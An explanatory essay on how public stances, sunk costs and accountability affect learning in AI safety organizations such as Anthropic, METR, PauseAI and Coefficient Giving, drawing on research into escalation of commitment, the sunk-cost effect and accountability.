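# How public stances and sunk commitments block learning in AI safety organizations

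## How organizations learn from acting, and what commitment does to that

AI safety organizations are the companies, nonprofits, campaign groups and funders that try to reduce the danger from advanced AI. Their problem has few precedents, and nobody can tell them beforehand whether a street protest, a company policy or a research grant will make a catastrophe less likely. Many of them therefore learn by acting, which means they take a step partly to find out from its outcome which strategy works. What they find out is useful only if they then update, changing their beliefs and the plans based on them as much as the evidence warrants.

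But most steps worth taking are also commitments. A campaign group builds its demand into its name, a company publishes a promise, or a funder puts years of grants into one approach. Some of the money, time or reputation that goes into such a step becomes a sunk cost, which no later choice can recover. A public stance also attracts people who will notice if the organization backs away from it. Psychologists and political scientists have studied both effects for decades, mostly outside AI. There is also a serious case for making commitments, since a promise is of little use to the people relying on it if its maker can drop it at the first inconvenience.

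### Who acts, and what they hope to learn

OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 language model from the public because it feared malicious use. It later adopted what OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies what it learns to make the next one safer. Safety frameworks, the published company policies that link dangerous AI capabilities to required safeguards, take a similar approach. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) likened them to a minimum viable product, a rough first version of software that a firm releases to find its faults, but added that companies should not confuse this approach with traditional risk management.

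Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect in July 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that it hoped rivals would adopt similar policies and that these might then inform law, so the RSP was also a test of whether one company's promise can influence an industry.

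Evaluators measure what AI systems can do and how well safeguards hold. The best known is probably METR, a nonprofit that publishes its findings to inform decisions by governments, companies and the public. METR prototyped the idea of tying safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. In October and November 2026, METR also published outside reviews of two sections of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators learn about the systems they test and, much less directly, about whether published evidence changes what developers do.

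Advocacy groups test claims about politics. PauseAI, an international volunteer movement, wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* explains how the group's actions are supposed to lead to that result. Protests, lobbying and public information produce awareness and support, politicians come to feel responsible, and a few governments start negotiating a treaty that others join. Any of these steps could fail even if the others work. For instance, protests might win press coverage without making any politician feel responsible.

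Funders hope to learn from the results of their grants. The largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It also shortened its grant investigations, and approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. The two reasons it gave were a growing expectation that transformative AI will come soon and a possible wave of new donors. Both concern changes in the world rather than the effects of its earlier grants. Whether those grants reduced risk is harder to learn, but it is what a funder most needs to know before tripling its spending.

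### The learning loop

An organization that learns by acting starts from a theory of change, acts on it, and observes the result. It then interprets the result and revises its plan, which guides its next action.

A small case from PauseAI's British chapter illustrates all the steps. The theory behind an open letter is that public criticism from legislators makes a company keep its word. In August 2025 the chapter published a letter from over 60 UK politicians criticising Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments, after the company failed to give the UK AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a 2026 review of the chapter's work, notes the sequence without claiming outright that the letter caused the change. If it did, the chapter should write more such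 letters. If Google would have granted access anyway, perhaps because of the press story that exposed the lapse, the outcome is little evidence that such letters work.

Interpretation is the step that depends most on people's prior beliefs. OpenAI called its release of ChatGPT a Rorschach test for the field, in which those who expected AI to advance in a sudden jump saw a setback for safety and those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn. Participants in the forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* likewise drew opposite lessons from the same three years of AI politics.

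The last step, revision, can be shallow or deep. The organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön defined learning as detecting and correcting error, and distinguished two kinds. In single-loop learning, an organization corrects the error but keeps its current policies and objectives. They compared this to a thermostat that turns on the heat when a room is too cold. In double-loop learning, the organization corrects the error by changing its underlying norms, policies or objectives, as if the thermostat could question whether 68 degrees was the right setting. The reference article *Chris Argyris* traces the distinction to a model with three parts: the things people try to keep within acceptable limits (the "governing variables"), the actions they take to do this, and the consequences. When the consequences are disappointing, people can look for another action, which is single-loop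 learning, or question the governing variables, which is double-loop learning.

PauseAI UK had a poor turnout in February 2025, which the organiser attributed to having been busy and preparing less. Preparing more would be a single-loop correction. Whether large protests bring governments any closer to a treaty is a double-loop question. An AI company makes a single-loop correction when it replaces a safety test that has become too easy. In 2026 Anthropic asked a double-loop question, whether capability thresholds persuade governments to act, and concluded that they mostly had not.

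In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, Argyris (1982) held that the vast majority of learning in organizations is single-loop, and that companies design their information systems, quality controls and audits for it. Errors are easily fixed as long as nobody has to question the original objectives or the competence of the people involved. He described the top managers of a large newspaper, who each tried to win in their dealings with one another. They insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial system would cure this. A year later some errors had gone, but the difficult ones were now hidden inside the new system, and the managers admitted that their rivalry had not eased.

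Argyris and Schön explained this by distinguishing people's espoused theory, the one they give when asked how they act, from their theory-in-use, which governs what they do. The theory-in-use that Argyris found almost everywhere is to win, keep unilateral control and avoid embarrassment, which discourages people from testing assumptions in the open. This applies to organizations that publish a theory of change, because a published theory is an espoused one. If a campaign's aim in practice is to grow, evidence that protests fail to move ministers may change its website but little of what it does. The newspaper is a single case, though, told by the consultant who advised it, and Argyris or his associates did most of the research on these models. The distinction between the two loops is useful whether or not the psychology behind it holds as widely as he thought.

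### How far a result should move a belief

"By as much as the evidence warrants" has an exact meaning in probability theory. Suppose an organization gives its strategy even odds of working, and then a sympathetic minister turns down a meeting, which is twice as likely if the strategy is failing as if it is working. Under Bayes' rule, the organization should halve its odds from 1:1 to 1:2, which lowers the probability that the strategy works from one half to one third. A second result of the same strength makes the odds 1:4, a probability of one in five, and a third makes them 1:8, or one in nine (about 11 percent).

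Now suppose the organization reads each result as neutral, equally likely whether the strategy works or not, because one minister had a full diary and the next was new to the job. It multiplies its odds by one each time, so its estimate stays at one half after three results or thirty. Each excuse may be reasonable on its own, but accepting them all is an error, and this can happen without anyone making a large mistake.

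The calculation assumes that the results are independent. If three ministers declined because the same adviser told them to, their refusals are closer to one result than to three. Some results really are neutral, or nearly so. Anthropic reported that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which rules out a strong argument that the risk is low but does not provide a strong argument that it is high.

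### When to go on

An organization should continue a strategy if the expected future benefit is greater than that of the best alternative use of the same money and time. A belief about whether the strategy works does not settle this, because the decision also depends on the alternatives. Past spending should not affect the decision, because it is the same whichever option the organization chooses.

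Suppose success would be worth 10 units of whatever the organization values, and failure would be worth nothing. Suppose also that the resources needed to finish would produce 3 units if used for the best alternative.

| Bad results so far | Odds of working | Probability of working | Expected benefit of going on | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1/2 | 5.0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 1/3 | 3.3 | 3 |
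| 2 | 1 to 4 | 1/5 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | 1/9 | 1.1 | 3 |

The organization should continue after the first bad result and switch after the second. The organization that treats every result as neutral still sees 5 against 3, so it never switches.

The rule of ignoring past spending excludes only what is gone whatever the organization does next. Trained volunteers, a mailing list or a working laboratory still count, because they make the next step cheaper. Any trust that the organization would lose by reversing itself in public also counts.

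Following the rule often means being patient, because some payoffs are slow. In August 2023, Manifund, a charity that gives budgets to individuals who then choose the grants, put $143,000 into a new research group called Timaeus. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a research organization that had received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant. Anyone reviewing the grant after twelve months would have seen none of this. Manifund values its stake at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has regranted altogether, though this valuation reflects how much a later funder paid and doesn't measure how much safer anyone is.

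Evidence can also be too noisy to act on. A single protest's turnout, for example, should shift beliefs only a little, whether it is good or bad. A year before its review, PauseAI UK's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people, and about 300 joined its march in February 2026. But it held that march jointly with another group. When a commenter raised this, the organiser agreed that 300 might overstate the trend and that any count of a moving crowd is rough.

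When most of the benefit comes from rare hits, even a run of failures is weak evidence that a programme is poor. If a good grant programme succeeds with one grant in 20 and a poor one with one in 100, ten straight misses are only about one and a half times as likely under the poor programme. That is less evidence than a single refusal from the minister in the earlier example. The same arithmetic shows why hits can't be counted without the misses. Manifund writes that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program", but no result of such a test could count against the programme.

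A further reason to persist is option value, the worth of being able to act later if circumstances change. PauseAI argues, in an appeal for funds, that the capacity to turn a sudden political opening into change has to exist before the opening comes. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the option's value depends on the probabilities. The British chapter hopes that after an AI disaster a march of a million people would push the prime minister into negotiating a pause. The commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* put the chance at about half a percent: 0.5 that protests keep doubling, times 0.1 for the disaster, times 0.1 for the government's response. The organiser put the disaster at 0.3 and thought a response fairly likely if it happened. If "fairly likely" means one half, and the 0.5 for protest growth is kept, the chance is 7.5 percent, fifteen times as high. Two informed people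 can differ this much about an option's value even when both are reasoning about the future.

Justified persistence means continuing because the forward-looking rule favours it. Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a failing course because of earlier choices or spending. The two can look identical from outside, and an organization may not know which it is doing, because slow results, noisy data and future opportunities can explain away almost any disappointment. A useful check is to imagine new managers who inherit the same staff, assets, obligations and evidence but made none of the earlier decisions. If they would choose the same course today, persistence is justified. It also helps to ask when slow results should have begun to appear, or how much a year would be too much to spend on keeping the option open. A planner who can answer has a reason for patience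 that evidence could still prove wrong.

### Where commitment breaks the loop

Commitment can interfere at every step. Members may identify so closely with the theory of change that giving it up would mean losing their place in the group or their self-image (identity lock-in). Planners may launch an action without a stopping criterion, a result named in advance that would lead them to end or change the project. During the action, people who must defend it may think up reasons it was right, which psychologists call defensive bolstering, and look less hard at how it is going. Those who want the strategy to succeed may interpret an unclear result as a sign that it is working. When the plan is due for revision, self-justification, the motive to show oneself and others that an earlier decision was right, can lead people to put more money into a failing plan. Leaders who see the failure plainly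 may still keep to the plan because of the audience cost, the support or trust they would lose by abandoning a public position.

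## Self-justification and sunk costs

The idea that people put more money into a failing plan because they chose it themselves goes back to an experiment published by the organizational psychologist Barry Staw in 1976. It is among the most cited studies of escalation, and many follow-up studies supported it, but several attempts to repeat it, including two recent ones with larger samples, did not find its central result. The evidence for the sunk cost effect has held up better, and that effect does not depend on people feeling responsible.

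### How responsibility is supposed to cause escalation

Suppose a manager freely picks one project over another, and the project gets bad results. The results clash with the manager's belief in their own competence, so the manager can either admit a mistake or treat the setback as temporary. Withdrawing makes the loss final, while investing more lets the manager keep treating the setback as temporary. If the project recovers, the first decision will look right. If it fails again, the manager has two decisions to justify and a stronger reason to invest again.

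This account predicts the extra spending only when people made the original choice themselves and it turned out badly. People who inherit a failing project have no decision of their own to defend, and people whose choice succeeded have no need to defend it. Simpler explanations, such as people liking the projects they pick, do not predict this interaction between choice and outcome.

Staw gave 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois the case of a company in decline. Some of them chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, would get an extra $10 million for research and development. The others read that another financial officer had already chosen. All of them saw five more years of results. In some versions the funded division had returned to profit while the other had declined further, and in the rest the reverse had happened. Each student then divided a further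 $20 million between the two divisions. Staw measured commitment by how much of this went to the division funded first.

According to *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), students who had made the first choice themselves gave it 64.8 percent of the new money after bad results and 46.0 percent after good ones. Staw also found an interaction between responsibility and results, with students who were responsible for a failure allocating the most. The interaction was small, accounting for about 2 percent of the variation that responsibility and results did not explain on their own.

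Armstrong and colleagues also pointed out that the case did not give students enough information to work out what a further dollar would earn in either division. A student who thought that research takes more than five years to pay off could sensibly back the division that was losing money. So although Staw showed that responsibility and bad news changed students' decisions, he could not show that the decisions got worse.

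### What the replications found

Armstrong and colleagues obtained Staw's original materials and changed the decision from research to advertising, and later to product design. All 365 of their students made the first choice themselves, the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect. Across seven comparisons, the students put an average of 54.1 percent of the money back into their first choice after bad results and about 55 percent after good ones. In five of the seven, they reinvested more after good results, the opposite of what Staw had found. Armstrong and colleagues also knew of an earlier failed replication by Singer and Singer, who had repeated only Staw's condition of responsibility and bad results. Their 96 participants reinvested 46 percent, compared with 64.8 percent for Staw's students.

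The change of subject from research to advertising might explain some of this, since advertising is supposed to work quickly or not at all. It can't explain the results of *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025), which followed Staw's procedure closely with 400 adults from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These participants also gave more to a division they had picked themselves. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations (d = 0.41), meaning the average person who made the first choice gave more than roughly two thirds of those who did not. But participants gave more after good results than after bad ones, the reverse of Staw's finding, and the interaction between choice and results was not significant.

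| Average given to the division funded first, out of $20 million | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| Staw, own first choice | $9.2 million | $13.0 million |
| Dhanda and colleagues, own first choice | $11.5 million | $8.4 million |
| Dhanda and colleagues, someone else's first choice | $9.0 million | $7.0 million |

After bad results, the people who had made the first choice gave it less than half of the new money. They cut back, but by less than people with no stake in the decision. If they had been justifying a failure, the gap between the two groups should have been wider after bad results than after good ones. It was narrower, at $1.4 million after bad results and $2.5 million after good ones, and Dhanda and colleagues did not include the $1.4 million gap among the pairwise differences they reported as significant.

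Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the Economics and Business Review (2021), translated Staw's case into Polish and analysed the answers of 365 people. Participants gave more to the division that was doing well, and it made no difference who had made the first choice. The sample was large enough that the study was likely to detect an effect well below 0.41. A defender of Staw could object that the study dropped a step from the original, in which students who made the first choice also wrote a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left this out because writing about a decision might affect people in other ways. But if writing down one's reasons helps create the commitment, they also removed part of the cause they were testing.

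The evidence therefore supports a tendency to favour one's own choice, whether it is going well or badly, but not a special urge to double down on failure. Even that tendency does not appear in every study. Białek and colleagues did not find it, and neither did Dhanda and colleagues in another of their studies, in which 568 people imagined a bet on whether a bus would arrive soon. Those who had made the bet themselves were no more willing to continue it than those who had taken it over from a friend. The catalogue of replications in FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* also lists a 2022 attempt by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, with mixed results.

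Staw may still have been right under narrower conditions. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, rebuilt the experiment to the standards of experimental economics and separated bad news from financial loss, since a project can do worse than hoped without losing money. Participants reacted differently to bad news when it came with a loss on an investment they had made themselves. This is some support for self-justification, but in a more limited form than the textbook version.

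The best evidence that responsibility matters when money is at stake comes from *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2023), in which 51 people played 100 rounds of simplified poker against a computer for a cash bonus. In each round they could bet more points to see another card or quit and keep their remaining points. In half of the rounds, the computer had already placed the early bets for them. Players were more likely to bet again when they had placed the earlier bets themselves. In two further experiments, this held even compared with rounds where an algorithm had placed the earlier bets optimally, so the effect was not just due to people picking better hands to play.

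Those experiments also addressed a rival explanation, that people may stay with their own choice because they still believe in it, without needing to justify themselves. People who choose for themselves usually get the option they like, whereas only some do when someone else chooses. Doerflinger and colleagues asked players which bets they preferred, and found that preference and responsibility both made people more likely to bet again. A meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), had found a small effect of preference, which they judged too weak to account for the effect of responsibility. However, the meta-analysis found no difference between studies where participants really made the first decision and studies that merely assigned it to them. Doerflinger and colleagues noted that this result is hard to reconcile with either explanation.

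For an AI safety organization, this evidence suggests looking for budget cuts that are too small, rather than the increases Staw described. When a funder's own grant programme disappoints, the funder will probably cut the budget by less than an outsider would, and it is likely to have given the programme too much from the start. Small cuts are harder to notice than increases because the funder can truthfully say that it responded to the evidence.

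Outsiders do not always decide better. In the card game, players who had not placed the earlier bets were more likely to quit hands worth playing. Real newcomers may give up too early, so anyone using the test of imagining new managers who made none of the earlier decisions has to imagine managers who know the project's prospects as well as the old ones do.

### Sunk costs without self-justification

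The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because money, effort or time has already gone into it. Researchers test it differently from self-justification, though people often treat the two as the same. To study sunk costs, they vary the amount already spent, whereas to study self-justification, they keep that amount the same and vary who made the decision. In Staw's experiment, $10 million had already been spent no matter who had chosen the division, so the amount spent could not explain the difference between his groups.

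*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) is the standard source. In one scenario, an airline has spent $10 million on a plane that radar cannot detect. The project is 90 percent complete when a rival brings out a plane that is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students asked to imagine being the airline's president, 41 said they would spend the last 10 percent of the funds to finish the plane. In another version, the airline has spent nothing yet and an employee proposes the same plane, and only 10 of 60 said they would spend the money.

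Arkes and Blumer then described the company in the third person, so the students were not responsible for anything. Of 58 students, 37 (64 percent) still wanted to finish the plane, compared with 85 percent when students imagined being the president. Personal involvement seems to have increased the effect, but most of the effect appeared without it. A new director who takes over a failing project may not want to see the money wasted, even with no earlier decision to defend.

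Arkes and Blumer proposed that people stick with sunk costs because they want to avoid waste. They asked students to imagine buying a frozen dinner for $3, then an identical one for $5 for a friend, who cancels after both are cooked. They can eat only one. Most students had no preference, but 21 would have eaten the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 one. Throwing away the more expensive dinner seems more wasteful, even though the buyer has no bad decision to defend.

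The economist Richard Thaler had offered a further explanation, which is that each additional unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss is the square root of its size, a ticket to a game costs 9, getting there through a blizzard is a loss of 16, and watching the game is worth 4 units of pleasure. Someone with a free ticket gets 4 − √16 = 0 by going, so they are indifferent. Someone who paid for the ticket feels −√9 = −3 if they stay at home, but 4 − √(9 + 16) = −1 if they go. They go because the blizzard adds less pain when they are already at a loss from the ticket.

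Sunk costs may also affect what people believe. Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Those whose company had already spent the money put it at 41 percent on average, and the others at 34 percent. Arkes and Blumer could not say whether the higher estimate led people to continue or came from their decision to continue. A seven-point difference can change a decision. In the earlier example of a strategy worth 10 units if it succeeds and an alternative worth 3, an organization should switch when the probability of success falls below 30 percent. If the true chance is 25 percent and past spending raises the estimate to 32, the organization will continue, and its calculation will look sound.

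Some classic demonstrations of the sunk cost effect are weaker than their fame suggests. In the best known, students imagined they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another that they expected to enjoy more, then found that both fell on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. In a later version, students imagined they had won both trips in a radio contest and spent nothing, and 44 of 86 still chose the $100 trip. Arkes and Blumer took the comparison as a test of personal involvement. It also suggests that many students may have assumed a $100 trip must be better, even though they were told they would enjoy the $50 one more.

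The theatre experiment is more convincing because it involved real purchases. Arkes and Blumer had a box office give discounts to randomly chosen season-ticket buyers. Over the first five plays, those who paid the full $15 used 4.1 tickets on average, and those who got a discount used about 3.3. The difference was barely significant on a one-sided test and disappeared by the second half of the season.

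*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined about 100 measurements and found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations. The effect was 0.58 for using something already paid for and 0.44 for continuing a project, a difference that could be due to chance. Familiarity with economics did not significantly reduce it. The effect on using a purchase faded with time since the payment, but the effect on continuing a project was larger when a long time had passed between the first investment and the next. Strategies that take years to test may therefore be especially prone to it.

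Results vary widely around the average, and most of the studies used imaginary scenarios. Roth and colleagues describe a field experiment in Zambia that found no evidence that households who paid more for a water purifier used it more. In a computer treasure hunt, most players ignored what they had spent on reaching an island when deciding whether to keep digging. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical stories and the opposite effect in actual choices. However, Roth and colleagues found larger effects for projects in surveys and field studies than in scenarios, though from few samples. It seems reasonable to expect sunk costs to influence an organization's decisions about a long project, but not to assume that they explain any particular decision to continue.

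Politicians have openly used sunk costs as an argument. When the US Congress reviewed the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway in 1981, Senator Jeremiah Denton said that stopping a project after spending $1.1 billion would be an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' money. Senator Jim Sasser called termination "a serious waste of funds already invested". Both senators may have had other motives for supporting the canal, as Arkes and Blumer conceded, but they evidently expected this argument to persuade people. People can also create sunk costs on purpose. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get new plants under construction before protesters noticed, because nobody would stop them once a million tons of steel and concrete were in the ground.

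### What organizations add

Most participants in these experiments decide alone, in less than an hour, and go home. An organization's decisions involve people who have to work together afterwards, and this creates reasons to continue that do not depend on anyone's self-image. Researchers usually sort the causes of escalation into four groups, which Sleesman and colleagues also used in their meta-analysis:

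- Project causes are features of the venture itself, such as a late payoff or a high cost of closing down.
- Psychological causes include self-justification and the sunk-cost effect.
- Social causes come from other people, for example the wish to save face or to look consistent.
- Structural causes lie in how the organization works, including its budgets, internal politics and departments.

Causes of escalation that lie in the project itself are the hardest to tell apart from good reasons to continue. In 2018 Dustin Sleesman gave California's high-speed railway as an example of escalation, and Delaware Public Media (2018) reported that the railway's projected cost had more than tripled since voters approved it. But under the forward-looking rule, which counts only future costs and benefits, a tripled estimate does not settle whether the state should have stopped.

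Budgets can make it rational for an organization to continue work that is wasteful for everyone else. Suppose a safety group has a grant that it can spend only on one campaign and must return if the campaign ends. In the earlier example, three bad results reduced the expected benefit of continuing to 1.1 units, while the best alternative was worth 3. But only the funder could put the returned money toward that alternative. The group would get nothing by stopping, so it does better by continuing. Its staff may understand the evidence and still carry on. Only the funder can change this, by letting grantees keep some of the money for another purpose when they stop.

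Career concerns can also keep managers committed to failing projects. Armstrong and colleagues observed that a manager whose future depends on avoiding bad decisions may support a project until it succeeds, and that this can be rational for the manager even when it is irrational for the firm. Continuing a project with a one in nine chance of success still gives the manager some chance of a good record, whereas closing it puts a failure on that record immediately. If the manager is likely to leave the job before the project ends, a successor will have to explain the outcome.

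A department set up to run one programme loses its staff, its budget and its place in meetings if the programme closes. Its members usually know the most about the work, so the leadership relies on them to report how it is going. Even honest reports of real progress on assigned tasks can mislead the leadership when no one has the job of asking whether those tasks still make sense. An AI company's evaluation team could be in this position if its tests no longer affected any decision, and so could a nonprofit's lobbying office in a capital where its proposal had lost all support.

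People outside the project do not necessarily correct the problem. *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do*, an article Sleesman wrote for his university, describes research on chief executives who persist with failing strategies. Their managers are afraid to disagree openly, and outside analysts praise the executives as bold and decisive. Both groups give the chief executive a reason to think the strategy has support, and the managers' silence leaves the analysts little reason to doubt it.

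Sleesman and his co-authors reviewed the case of an English hospital that kept up unsafe practices and inefficient policies for more than a decade, even as patients complained, death rates rose and outside bodies investigated. Sleesman attributes this to a culture that strongly emphasized optimism, in which employees concentrated on positive feedback and dismissed evidence of mistakes. Unlike Staw's student, who was defending a $10 million choice, many of the people who worked at the hospital over those years would have had no part in adopting its policies, so a need to justify their own decisions cannot be the whole explanation. They joined an organization where the accepted response to bad news was to look for something more encouraging.

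The hospital case shows how long escalation can last when the warning signs include deaths, which are easier to count than most of the evidence an AI safety organization has. It does not prove that optimism caused the failure. Researchers studied the hospital because it had gone badly wrong, and they may never have looked at equally optimistic hospitals that were safe.

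## Answering for a decision before and after it is made

Making people explain their decisions to someone else is an obvious safeguard against escalation, but whether it works depends a good deal on when they have to do it. Under pre-decisional accountability, people who have not yet taken a position expect to have to justify their views, and they tend to respond by looking for objections. Under post-decisional accountability, people have to defend a position they have already taken, and they tend to look for supporting reasons.

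### Thinking before or after taking a stand

The main evidence comes from an experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, capital punishment, tuition fees at the University of California and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some people wrote down their thoughts on the issues before rating each policy on seven-point scales, such as unfair to fair, and others gave their ratings first.

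The experimenters promised one group that nobody could trace their answers. Everyone else expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about this partner's views, some expected a consistent liberal, and some expected a consistent conservative. The partner would see their ratings, but the experimenters told all the groups that their written thoughts would stay confidential, so nobody had an obvious reason to use them to impress the partner.

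Two coders then scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which measures how many sides of an issue a person sees and how well the person connects them. Someone who said only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. Someone torn between disgust at certain crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. To score 5, a person had to relate such concerns to each other, for instance by supporting the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt was certain. The score did not depend on which side the person took.

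| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position stated first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, expecting a partner with unknown views raised the average score from 1.56 to 2.05. Among those who had already stated a position, expecting the same kind of partner lowered it from 1.64 to 1.39.

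Stating a position did not simplify people's thinking when they had no audience. They scored 1.64, which was not significantly different from the 1.56 of those who wrote their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues had predicted some simplification even in private, because people might want to reassure themselves. A private stand may still have had some effect. In this mostly liberal group, people without an audience listed an average of 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue if they had already given their ratings, and 1.75 if they had not.

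Everyone who expected a conversation learned about it before writing or rating anything, but only some had time to set out their thoughts before committing to a position. Warning people early that they will have to justify themselves may therefore do little good if they take a position straight away.

### Conformity, self-criticism and bolstering

Tetlock and colleagues explained the results with a model in which people look for the easiest way to give an acceptable account of themselves. When people know what the audience thinks and have not yet committed to a position, they can simply agree with the audience. On a scale where 7 was the most liberal, people who wrote their thoughts first averaged 4.80 with no audience, 5.49 when they expected a liberal audience and 4.37 when they expected a conservative one.

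This conformity was less calculating than assumed in the model. People who gave their ratings first did not move significantly towards the audience, though they should have if they had been agreeing automatically. The shift also shrank once the analysis accounted for the thoughts people had written in private. Many had apparently tried to see the issue as their partner would and partly persuaded themselves.

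People can't simply agree with an audience when they don't know its views. If they haven't yet committed to a position, they have a reason to anticipate objections from several directions, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism. Once they have taken a position, changing it may make them look as if they lack the courage of their convictions, so they put most of their effort into defensive bolstering, or justifying the position they took.

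The differences were reliable but modest. Even the highest average, 2.05, was only about halfway between seeing one side of an issue and acknowledging two. A more complex view is also not always more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite research in which accountability made people more easily distracted by information with little relevance to the question.

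Choosing open-minded people may not solve the problem. Participants who scored high on a test of dogmatism had simpler thoughts overall, but they were no more prone than others to bolster a position they had taken. This is weak evidence, because the experiment was not designed to detect such differences between people.

### Insecure managers and sceptical boards

When an audience has power over someone's job, bolstering can lead that person to put more resources into a failing policy. In *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action*, Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti summarise Fox and Staw's 1979 experiment, in which business students played administrators whose policy was getting bad results. Fox and Staw varied how secure the administrators' jobs were and how much resistance the policy had met. Those with insecure jobs who also faced strong resistance put the most resources into the policy.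 Tetlock and colleagues describe the resistance as coming from a sceptical board of directors.

A manager who pushed a policy past a doubtful board has more to explain if it fails, and one who could lose the job has more reason to avoid having to explain. The board's scepticism therefore gives the manager a motive to keep the policy going, even though the board may think it keeps the manager careful. This result calls for caution because it comes from a simulation with students, and because several later studies failed to repeat the central finding of Staw's original escalation experiment.

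### When accountability improves judgment

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes it worse. Accountability is most likely to make people think harder and more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be reasonably well informed, care about accuracy, be more interested in how people reached a judgment than in what they concluded, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

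These conditions are hard to meet. Tetlock told Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. If people think an audience has no right to question them, they may assert their views more forcefully or stop engaging. He also warned that laboratory results do not translate simply to politics, where leaders answer to several audiences at once and each side tries to influence the other. When a policy fails, some administrations stick with it, while others back away to limit the damage.

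Professionals often know what their audience wants. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies discussed advertising copy. Making them accountable could lead them to emphasize whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Increased accountability may work less well on people who have already indulged a bias, according to a study reported by the Mendoza School of Business. Solomon, one of the researchers, said that people often continue with a biased decision because they see it as the right one. An exploratory analysis suggested pride as a possible reason.

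### Judging the process or the result

Process accountability means judging people only on how they made a decision, and outcome accountability means judging them only on the result. Process accountability should make it easier to abandon a failing project, because a manager can admit that the project failed and still show that starting it was reasonable.

Laboratory studies mostly support this. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, list experiments in which process accountability led people to search more thoroughly for information and give better-calibrated probabilities. In another experiment they list, by Simonson and Staw, it reduced escalation. But Patil and colleagues doubted that these benefits would carry over to real organizations. Participants usually did not know which methods their evaluators considered good, so they had to find an approach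 that almost anyone would accept. Employees generally do know, and can satisfy their evaluators by following the accepted procedure even if it is a poor one.

Part of the apparent benefit of process accountability could also have come from feeling respected. In the experiments, people in the process groups often expected an interview about their reasoning, which may have suggested that the researchers valued their contribution, while those in the outcome groups sometimes got only a bonus for correct answers.

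A much longer experiment found an advantage for outcome accountability. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,850 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament with 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Researchers randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, process or an equal mixture of both. Process scores depended partly on habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and partly on how useful other forecasters found the written reasoning.

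Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a forecast and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. If someone gives a 75 percent chance to an event that then happens, the score is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. The outcome group's averaged forecasts scored 0.28, the mixed group's 0.30 and the process group's 0.33. On a question with two possible answers, someone who put about 63 percent on the right answer would score 0.28, and someone who put about 59 percent on it would score 0.33. The gap grew over the ten months.

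In a separate comparison, forecasters with no accountability scored 0.41, and those held accountable for outcomes scored 0.28. This difference is harder to interpret because, as Chang and colleagues noted, the two groups were not well matched. The forecasters with no accountability also got no feedback, so they had less opportunity to learn from their errors.

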